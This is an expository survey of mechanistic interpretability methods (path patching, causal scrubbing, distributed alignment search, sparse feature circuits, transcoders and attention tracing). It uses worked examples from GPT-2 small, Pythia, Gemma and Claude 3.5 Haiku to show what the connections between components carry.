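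Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two orders, partly because the combined signals into head 9.9 point in roughly opposite directions, with a negative cosine similarity. But opposite directions alone do not establish two mechanisms, because the two orders could give different values of one signal. This would fit the finding by Merullo and colleagues that moving a signal from one end of a single direction to the other changes which of the two positions head 9.9 avoids. The grouping of the circuits is stronger evidence for two mechanisms, because the comparison ignores whether a signal is positive or negative.

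The pattern is similar across languages. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits for different languages reused many of the same components. But when the comparison also included the signals, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Some signals are therefore common to all four languages, while others are specific to one.

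Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. Across the six language pairs, the distance between circuits correlated with the difference in syntax (0.83) and with how distantly the languages are related (0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma-2. Six pairs is a small sample, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Research had already shown that the same head can respond to different signals in different tasks. In an earlier study of GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with one in which the prompt describes, for instance, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the pencil's colour. The two circuits together contained 32 heads, and 25 of these (78 percent) were in both. Most of the heads that copy the answer were shared.

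The queries of these copying heads receive different information in the two tasks. In the indirect object task, the S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid. In the colour task, content gatherer heads supply information about the object in the question, which indicates where to attend. Path patching finds an edge into the query in both cases, so Merullo and colleagues had to use attention patterns and further interventions to work out that the two edges have opposite functions.

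The S-inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they attend to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones, and the model answers only 49.6 percent of the questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads and one negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7 percent, while intervening on the three S-inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5 percent. The copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The connections already existed, and the intervention changed only what passed along them.

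These experiments suggest one way to interpret the large overlaps that Li and Subramani found between the components unrelated tasks use. A shared head may perform the same operation in each task, such as copying whatever it attends to, while the signals that direct it differ. A list of shared heads can't show whether the signals are shared too.

### What heads move and what MLP blocks read

ACC and ACC++ explain where a head attends, but not what information it moves. The second head in the counting model of Huang and colleagues attends almost entirely to the letter after the bar, whatever the count is. Tracing the cause of its attention would show how it finds that letter, but not that it moves the count through its values and drops the letter's identity. Merullo and colleagues examined one case of value composition, between the duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads, but their scores measure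 only whether the later head's weights can read a direction.

These methods also reveal little about what MLP blocks read. Franco and Crovella left the blocks out of their 2024 analysis. ACC++ includes them as senders but does not trace which earlier components caused an MLP block to write a signal. In the counting model, the trace could therefore lead back to the first MLP block without showing that the block had made the first head's approximate count more precise.

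In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) score edges into MLP blocks and into the queries, keys and values of heads. They run each of two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model with no other text and record how the activations differ. An edge from an earlier component gets a high score if the difference between that component's outputs on two contrasting prompts lies along the direction the receiver would need to tell the answers apart.

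This method scores queries, keys and values separately, but each score is still a single number, and the method considers only the last token position. By this measure, the S-inhibition heads depend mainly on their keys, whereas Wang and colleagues found by path patching that the heads' values matter most. The two methods measure different things. Saurez and colleagues look at how well a head's own output fits the direction of the answer, but the S-inhibition heads act mostly through later heads.

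MLP blocks are harder to analyse from their weights than heads are. A head's query ignores most of the stream's dimensions, but an MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and can respond to every dimension, so its weights may not rule out any part of a sender's output. Each neuron also applies a nonlinear function to its input, so its response to one feature can depend on which others are present. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, c + l - 10)$ for a count $c$ and a letter's number $l$. If the letter's number is 2, changing the count from 3 to 5 leaves the output at 0. If the letter's number is 7, the same change raises the output from 0 to 2. The neuron's weights are the same in both cases, so they do not show on which prompts it responds to the count.

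## Whether better-chosen patches can identify what is passed on

In the earlier example, a counterfactual that changed only the count distinguished the receiver of the count from the receiver of the letter. A defender of path patching can therefore reply that the problem is the choice of inputs, not the method. If two inputs differ in only one feature, and patching a path from one input's run into the other's changes the answer, the path must carry something that depends on that feature.

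This reply is correct, but how much it helps depends on whether a researcher can construct such inputs and on what else changes with the chosen feature.

### Separating a name from its position

Wang and colleagues constructed such inputs for the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads could pass on the name itself (avoid "John") or its position (avoid the second name). Counterfactuals with Alice, Bob and Charlie change both, so they made three more specific changes to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

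- **Random names.** Alice replaces Mary and Bob replaces John throughout. The repeated name stays in the same place, but it is no longer a name in the reference sentence.
- **Swapped order.** John now comes first and Mary second. The name to avoid is still "John", but its place has changed.
- **Swapped roles.** Mary gives the drink, so both the name and the place now indicate the wrong person.

Combinations of these changes give six datasets. The researchers inserted all four heads' outputs on each dataset into runs on the reference sentences and recorded the average logit difference.

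| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let $s_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and let $s_{\text{name}}$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random and inverted name. The logit difference is then roughly

$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}},$$

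with an average error of 7 percent of the original value. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. All six measurements lie above the formula, by 0.28 on average, so the model may also have a slight preference for "Mary" that depends on neither signal. These are activation patches, so the effects do not belong to any single edge.

Wang and colleagues then used the same approach to find where the position signal comes from. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position differed. This produced at least 88 percent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement sentences had a different name in the same position, the drop was less than 8 percent. Huang and colleagues had concluded from their samples that two of the duplicate-token heads copy the name, not the position. Both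 results can hold if those heads write the name but later components make little use of it.

Even with these datasets, "position" is ambiguous. Swapping the first two names changes whether John comes first or second, his absolute position in the sentence, and the distance between his two mentions. Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position by replacing the heads' outputs with those from sentences with a longer opening, which changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. They expect most of the signal to concern the distance between the two mentions. But a longer opening changes neither this distance nor the order of the names, so the test cannot separate the two. Adding words between the two mentions would change the distance and keep the order. Wang and colleagues say they do not have a complete answer to what the signals are.

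### Changing only the year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the circuit that ACDC's edges later matched. It handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. Their counterfactual changes only the last two digits of the start year, to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, many of which are wrong.

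Hanna and colleagues measured the total probability of the two-digit years above the start year minus the total probability of the rest. The unpatched model scored 81.7 percent over 10,000 prompts. Patching the direct paths to the logits showed that the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 affected this score most. An MLP block cannot read the start year from an earlier position, so they next patched paths from earlier components into these blocks. The block in layer 9 relied on head 9.1, and the block in layer 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

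To test the circuit, they gave the 01 input to everything outside it, and the score fell only to 72.7 percent. When they gave the 01 input to the circuit and the normal input to the rest, the score was −36.6 percent. The score can go below zero because the model prefers years soon after the start year, and when the start year is 01, most of those years come before the start year in the normal input.

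The two inputs differ only in two digits, so the paths in this circuit must carry something about the start year. But replacing 32 with 01 changes the exact year, the decade and the rough size of the number all at once. A path that carried only the decade would also show an effect for nearly every prompt. Replacing 32 with 38 would keep the decade the same and help distinguish these possibilities.

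Hanna and colleagues settled the question instead by multiplying the components' outputs by the unembedding matrix. The heads mostly promote the start year itself, the MLP blocks in layers 9 and 10 promote later years, and the block in layer 11 promotes roughly the 50 years after the start year. Path patching identified the connections, but the evidence that the heads pass on a year and the MLP blocks compare it with others comes largely from this direct reading of the outputs.

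### One route and three variables

The cleanest use of feature-isolating inputs is in a task whose inputs contain only a few known variables. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to take a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and to give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

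For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.9, so the answer is 15. Three separately trained models averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

The formula suggests a model might compute $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, then the answer. Darade and Thorat first looked for these quantities with linear probes, which predict a quantity as a weighted sum of the entries of an activation. At the token for $D$, the probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96 percent of the variance in the quotient. These results are consistent with the model computing the quotient at this token and sending it to the positions where it writes the answer, but they don't establish that it does so.

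They tested this by patching the route from the token for $D$ to the output positions. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from this token with those from a second prompt, the donor. The token's residual stream did not change, so no other position received the change. Each original prompt had three donors: one with a different $N$, one with a different $B$, and one with a different $D$.

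The table shows what should happen to the prompt above under two hypotheses. The donors are invented, but the last column gives the results for all the tested prompts.

| Donor | Donor's own answer | Patched answer if the route carries $N/B^D$ | Patched answer if it carries only $D$ | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 100$ | 6 | 6 | 15 | original answer in 100% of cases |
| $B = 10$ | 5 | 9 | 15 | original answer in 100% of cases |
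| $D = 2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

The 9 in the second row is what the model would answer if the route delivered a quotient of 25.5 while the model still got the base, 16, from elsewhere, since 25 divided by 16 leaves a remainder of 9. In the experiment, the answer did not change when the donor had a different $N$ or $B$. The output positions therefore behave as if they receive only the digit position from this token, although its activations also contain the quotient. The result also rules out $B^D$ as what they effectively receive, because $B^D$ depends on the base.

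The probes had been misleading partly because they could recover the intermediate quantities quite well even from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

For $N$ and $B$, the finding is a null result. The score counts only whole answers, so a small change in the logits would not appear in it. In a separate search, Darade and Thorat found that the output positions also receive $N$ and $B$ by other routes, so a redundant copy arriving from the token for $D$ could go unused. They therefore claim only that the route's "behaviorally effective" information concerns $D$. They also allow that the quotient might be worked out at the output positions, whose computation they did not analyse.

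This design requires a complete list of the variables. Nobody has one for ordinary text, where many features change together. Replacing "John" with "Mary" changes the spelling, the gender and how common the name is. A path that passes on only gender would respond to that replacement and not to replacing "John" with "Paul", but a researcher would try "Paul" only after thinking of gender.

### Which inputs are interchangeable

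Input-swap graphs reduce the need to guess. A researcher chooses one component and a set of inputs. For every ordered pair of inputs, the researcher runs the model on the first, gives the second to the chosen component alone, and measures how much the output changes. Each input is a node in the graph, and strong links join inputs that can replace each other at this component with little effect. The researcher then looks for groups of linked inputs and asks what the inputs in each group have in common.

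For name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the groups largely match the recipient's name, as expected of a head that copies the recipient. Finding this did not require designing sentences that isolate the name. The method needs many runs, since 100 inputs make 9,900 ordered pairs, and it can reveal only features that vary within the chosen set.

The groups resemble the preimages of Huang and colleagues, but they depend on the model's output instead of a distance between activations, so there is no need to decide how small a difference must be to have no effect on the rest of the model. However, two inputs can be interchangeable even when the chosen component distinguishes them, because later components may discard the distinction. Suppose a component passes on the sum of two numbers, and the model outputs only whether the sum is even. Replacing a sum of 6 with a sum of 4 doesn't change the output,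 so both belong to one group, although the component passes on different values for them.

Links can also hold in only one direction. If the output is $a \times b$ and a component holds $b$, patching a different value of $b$ into an input with $a = 0$ leaves the output unchanged. Patching in the other direction, into an input with $a = 5$, changes it. Groups are easiest to interpret when the output preserves a lot of detail and the feature has few possible values.

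Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead starts from an explicit hypothesis about what feature each node passes on. Under that hypothesis, inputs with the same value of a node's feature should be interchangeable at that node. The test therefore replaces the node's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input that has the same feature value. It does the same for earlier nodes, drawing a separate input for each one based on the feature claimed for it. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

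The path-patching test of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaces the inputs to paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing also replaces the inputs to the important paths, while keeping the claimed feature fixed, so it tests claims about what the paths pass on as well as which paths matter.

The letter-counting task shows which errors the test can detect. For the string "aab|a", the right answer is 2. If the claim is that a head passes on only the letter, the test may take the head's output from "abb|a", where the count is 1, and the answer will be wrong. If the claim is that the head passes on only the count, the test may take the output from "bba|b", where the count is also 2, and the answer stays at 2.

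But the claim that the head passes on both the letter and the count also passes the test, because every replacement that keeps both also keeps the count. In general, a hypothesis that is too detailed passes the test whenever a coarser version of it does. To find out what the rest of the model needs from the head, the researcher has to look for the coarsest feature that still passes the test.

### Patching part of an output

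All these methods replace a component's whole output, or everything that one component sends another. Subspace patching replaces only the part that lies along chosen directions. For a single direction $v$ of length one, with activation $h_b$ on the base input and $h_s$ on the source input, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + (v^{\top} h_s - v^{\top} h_b)\,v.$$

The patch replaces the activation's value along $v$ with the source's value and leaves every direction orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. If a head writes a count along one direction and a letter along another, a researcher can replace the count without finding two inputs that differ only in the count.

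The direction is usually unknown. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds it by training.

1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task, with a variable such as whether the repeated name comes first or second.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm determines what the answer should be if this variable took its value from the source and everything else came from the base.
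3. Gradient descent adjusts the direction, while the model's own weights stay fixed, until patching along it makes the model give those answers as often as possible.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree. The researcher still has to propose the variable, because the variable determines which answers the training rewards.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used the method to follow the position signal through GPT-2 small. Accuracy was about 70 percent for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8, at the final "to", and about 48 percent for a direction in the output of that layer's attention block. It was zero for any single head in the layer and less than 20 percent for heads 8.6 and 8.10 together. These results suggest that the signal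 is spread over several heads, so patching one sender can miss much of it. A single head may still carry part of the signal, since the score counts only complete changes of answer.

### A direction that works without being in use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a subspace patch can have the intended effect by way of directions that play no part in the model's normal running. Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden numbers and one output:

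$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input $x$. The first hidden number varies with $x$ but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is always zero. The third carries $x$ from input to output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a source with $x = 3$ into a base with $x = 1$. The activations are $(3, 0, 3)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, and the chosen direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The value along $v$ is $3/\sqrt{2}$ on the source and $1/\sqrt{2}$ on the base, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ to the base gives

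$$(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 1 + 1 = 3.$$

The model now behaves as if its input were 3, as it would if the researcher had patched the third number. The first number differed between the inputs, and the patch turned part of that difference into a change in the second number, which does affect the output.

| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
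| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| $h_1$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Replacing both of the first two numbers has no effect, but replacing them along only one direction has the full effect. A researcher can therefore be suspicious when patching a subspace has a much larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it.

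Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix of an MLP block turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so it erases at least 2,304 dimensions. The hidden numbers can differ between inputs along these dimensions without changing what the block adds to the residual stream. Changes along the remaining dimensions can add almost anything to the stream, including signals that the block does not normally send.

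They tested this on sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in its hidden layer. The table compares this direction with others. A fall of 100 percent means the average logit difference reaches zero.

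| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the whole residual stream there | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without the part that the output matrix erases | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the MLP block's whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |

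Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect need not reflect anything the block learned.

The direction in the residual stream passed similar checks. The name movers' queries can read most of it, and removing the rest lowered its effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. It is also close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept it as a faithful representation of the position signal. They argue that a change in the answer is insufficient evidence on its own, but they do not reject subspace patching.

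### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that Makelov and colleagues discovered facts about distributed representations, and that the test Makelov and colleagues used also rules out directions that Wu and colleagues consider correct.

In the small network, the correct direction is supposedly $h_3$, or $(0, 0, 1)$. Wu and colleagues split it into a part that does not affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with only the remainder preserves 20 percent of the effect, so by this test $h_3$ is an illusion too.

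The same calculation gives 40 percent for the suspect direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, so that direction looks better than the correct one. Makelov and colleagues scale the remainder to length one before patching along it, which changes the numbers. In this network, scaling turns both remainders into the same direction, which keeps the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling would make the loss for $h_3$ larger, but the calculation shows that it removes the loss. Neither version of the test tells the correct direction from the suspect one, so the main point of the reply still holds.

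Looking for states that the network could not produce does not help either. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 3)$, which is as impossible in normal running as $(2, 1, 1)$. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in their example are artificial, because one can rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer so that the suspect direction takes the role of $h_3$. They add that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. Researchers who want to know what one component passes to another cannot mix components freely, so the objection is weaker for their work than for the small network.

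The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider switching 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find anything, since they often see much higher accuracies when a variable is present. They note that the fall in logit difference can mislead. If the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's behaviour hardly changes. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that several heads contribute to this signal, so three components that each shift the logit difference by half could together reverse the answer.

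The figures of 46.7 percent for one direction and −8 percent for the block that contains it both use the logit difference, so the choice of measure does not explain the contrast. The two groups also reach similar conclusions about this block. Wu and colleagues conclude from the low accuracy that its activations carry hardly any information about position, while Makelov and colleagues conclude from the contrast that the block does not normally pass the signal on.

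In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues patched one direction in GPT-2 XL so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The criticism in the reply is stronger for this experiment, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it might work for no other pair. Each direction also corresponds to a trivial algorithm that returns whatever answer belongs to the source. In the name experiment, by contrast, they tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

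### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, so it can find a variable only if the model stores it in a linear subspace. Some features may have a more complicated form, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. A researcher could replace the rotation with any reversible function, patch some of the transformed coordinates, and then reverse the transformation.

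Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the method uninformative, because under fairly weak assumptions one can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. The assumptions include, roughly, that different inputs give different activations and that changing the activations can produce every possible output.

This is because such a function can itself perform the algorithm's computation. If an activation still identifies the input, the function can compute the value the proposed variable would have on that input and place it in a separate coordinate. After the patch, the reverse function can choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer, even if the network does not compute the variable anywhere.

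Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. With non-linear alignments, language models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task. The smallest trained models in the Pythia family reached near-perfect alignments, although they cannot do the task. A perfect score therefore does not show that a network uses the algorithm, or even that it can produce the right answers without the intervention.

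The result does not apply to linear alignments, which are too restricted to fit everything. But a researcher who allows only linear alignments is assuming that the network stores information linearly, and will miss any variable stored in another way. With more flexible alignments, a good fit may come from the alignment function instead of the network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two risks.

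Their experiments suggest that simplicity is informative. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect alignment, as one would expect if the model were learning to represent the variable in a more accessible form. A researcher can therefore run the same search on an untrained network for comparison. If an equally simple alignment succeeds there, its success on the trained model is no evidence that the model learned to pass the variable on.

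## Whether connecting features instead of components closes the gap

Distributed alignment search can only test a variable that a researcher has already proposed. Another approach uses an algorithm to find the variables and makes them the nodes of the graph. If a node is a feature such as "the subject is plural" instead of a whole head, an edge from it to "the next word is a plural verb" would show both what information the later part of the model uses and what it computes from that information.

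More detailed labels on the edges between whole components don't close the gap. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) divide the credit for a prediction among paths through the model, using a single run and no patching. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they recover three connections that Wang and colleagues had described and correctly identify whether each runs through queries, keys or values. But these labels do not show whether the S-inhibition heads pass on a name or a position.

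### Circuits built from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

The directions $v_i$ are the same for every input, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of direction $i$ on this input. The term $b$ is a constant, and the error $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the sum leaves out. Training favours a small error and few nonzero strengths. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually label it by reading texts on which its strength is high.

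In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used these features and the errors as the nodes of a circuit. They studied pairs such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", which call for "has" and "have". For each node, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much the model's preference between the two verbs changes when the node takes its value from the other sentence. They kept the nodes with large effects, then selected edges in the same way.

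In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, a circuit of about 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits needed 500 and 50,000 nodes. This comparison favours features, because some of the nodes in the feature circuits are errors, and each error is a whole vector instead of a single number. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because features there respond to particular words that the test sentences lack.

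The circuits selected for interpretation were smaller, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others carry this information to the end of the relative clause, where further features detect the boundary. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, which means they account for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

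This is still more informative than a path from "girls" to the verb, because these features respond to the word's number. But an edge between features may pass through an MLP block, whose response to one feature depends on which others are present. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes the underlying limitation, which is that autoencoders compress activations and do not model what the network's components do with them.

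### A substitute for the MLP blocks

A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a version in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This is a cross-layer transcoder. It computes

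$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP block. The function JumpReLU returns its input if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

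Replacing the MLP outputs with a transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, to exclude the easy ones.

A local replacement model is built for a single prompt to match the original model more closely. It keeps the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run, and at each position and layer it adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but only because of this correction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

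In the resulting attribution graph, the nodes are active features, input tokens, possible outputs and the added corrections, which are called error nodes. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the target reads the vectors that the source writes, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If the source has a strength of 2 and $w_{s \to t}$ is 1.5, the edge adds 3 to the target's input. The incoming edges sum exactly to the target's input before the threshold is applied. Effects measured by path patching generally don't add up this way.

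Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then keep the edges responsible for about 98 percent of the influence that remains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same thresholds with a separate transcoder for each layer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

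Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. They grouped similar features by hand and found several parallel routes that differ in precision. The table shows two of them.

| Stage | Route for the last digit | Route for the rough size |
|---|---|---|
| at the two numbers | ends in 6; ends in 9 | about 30; about 59 |
| combining the two | one ends in 6, the other in 9 | a pair of rough sizes |
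| property of the sum | ends in 5 | about 92 |
| both routes together | ends in 95 | ends in 95 |

The "ends in 5" features are more general than the features that feed them. They also receive input from features for a 7 and an 8, so they respond the same way to 36 + 59 and 27 + 18 and do not preserve the original digits. The graph for one prompt cannot show this, because the features for 7 and 8 are inactive on 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues found the other inputs by examining the weights between all features that are active on two-digit sums.

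The transcoder needs the step that combines the two numbers, because a feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs. Let $g(x, y)$ be the input to a feature for the numbers $x$ and $y$. If each number contributes separately, then

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each number contributes separately to the input, the inputs for these two pairs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of the latter would therefore be positive too, and the feature would also respond to a pair with the wrong sum. Recognising particular pairs first and then merging them avoids this problem.

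Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by setting features to the negative of their normal strength. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route and left the rough size mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The graph is therefore better at predicting which part of the answer will change than what the new digit will be.

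Several features can also merge within a single prompt. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", three features respond to "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. All three feed the same later features, which promote a "D" at the right position in the acronym.

### Tracing why a head attends

In these graphs, one feature can affect another through the information a head moves, but not by changing where the head attends. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph leads from "Sally" straight to the output "Sally". It leaves out how the head finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier, which is what makes this an induction task.

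Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this information by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and substitute the resulting sums for the vectors at the query position $q$ and the key position $k$. Up to a fixed scaling, the score becomes

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_q)\, f_n(x_k)\; v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n + \dots,$$

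where the dots stand for terms that involve a constant or an error. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one query feature and one key feature. ACC++ divides the same scores using directions from the head's weights, whereas these directions come from a trained dictionary.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to know which heads to explain. This calculation is manageable only if an edge passes through a single attention layer, so they use autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. The drawback is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

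In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had copied information from "Aunt" to "Sally" that marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature in the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to suppress it in 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of the other heads fixed, probably because other heads otherwise compensate.

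The features at the two ends of an edge may not be enough to explain the edge. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features at "banana" feed a feature for plausible properties in the first case and one for discordant statements in the second, but the differences between the features at "banana" did not explain this. Different heads carried the edges, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

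The method explains each token's attention score, but researchers still have to search manually for the competing tokens that matter. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features attract attention to the right option. They could not trace in detail how the model computes those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

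### Subspaces in place of single features

Huang and Hahn (2025) object in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* that feature circuits differ from prompt to prompt because different features are active. They look for larger units that stay the same across prompts, such as a subspace that holds the previous token, whatever that token is. Such a subspace would act like a variable, with individual features as its possible values.

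Their method relies on many features being mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot also be "a". Suppose three such features lie in a horizontal plane and two other mutually exclusive features lie along the vertical axis. Every activation then combines one feature from each group. The activations fall along three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has close neighbours, but they spread out when projected onto a plane that mixes the two groups.

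The method therefore searches for a rotation $R$ that brings neighbours as close together as possible within each subspace:

$$\min_{R}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \sum_{n} \text{dist}\left(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right).$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of rotated activation $n$ in subspace $s$, and $\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}$ is its nearest neighbour there. Training starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges any two whose mutual information stays above a threshold.

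Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on five pieces of information from known circuits in GPT-2 small, including the giver's name, the giver's position and the start year in the greater-than task. They patched one subspace at a time from an input in which that information differed. If one subspace holds the information, nearly all of the effect should come from patching it. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the effects are equal and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all of the effect.

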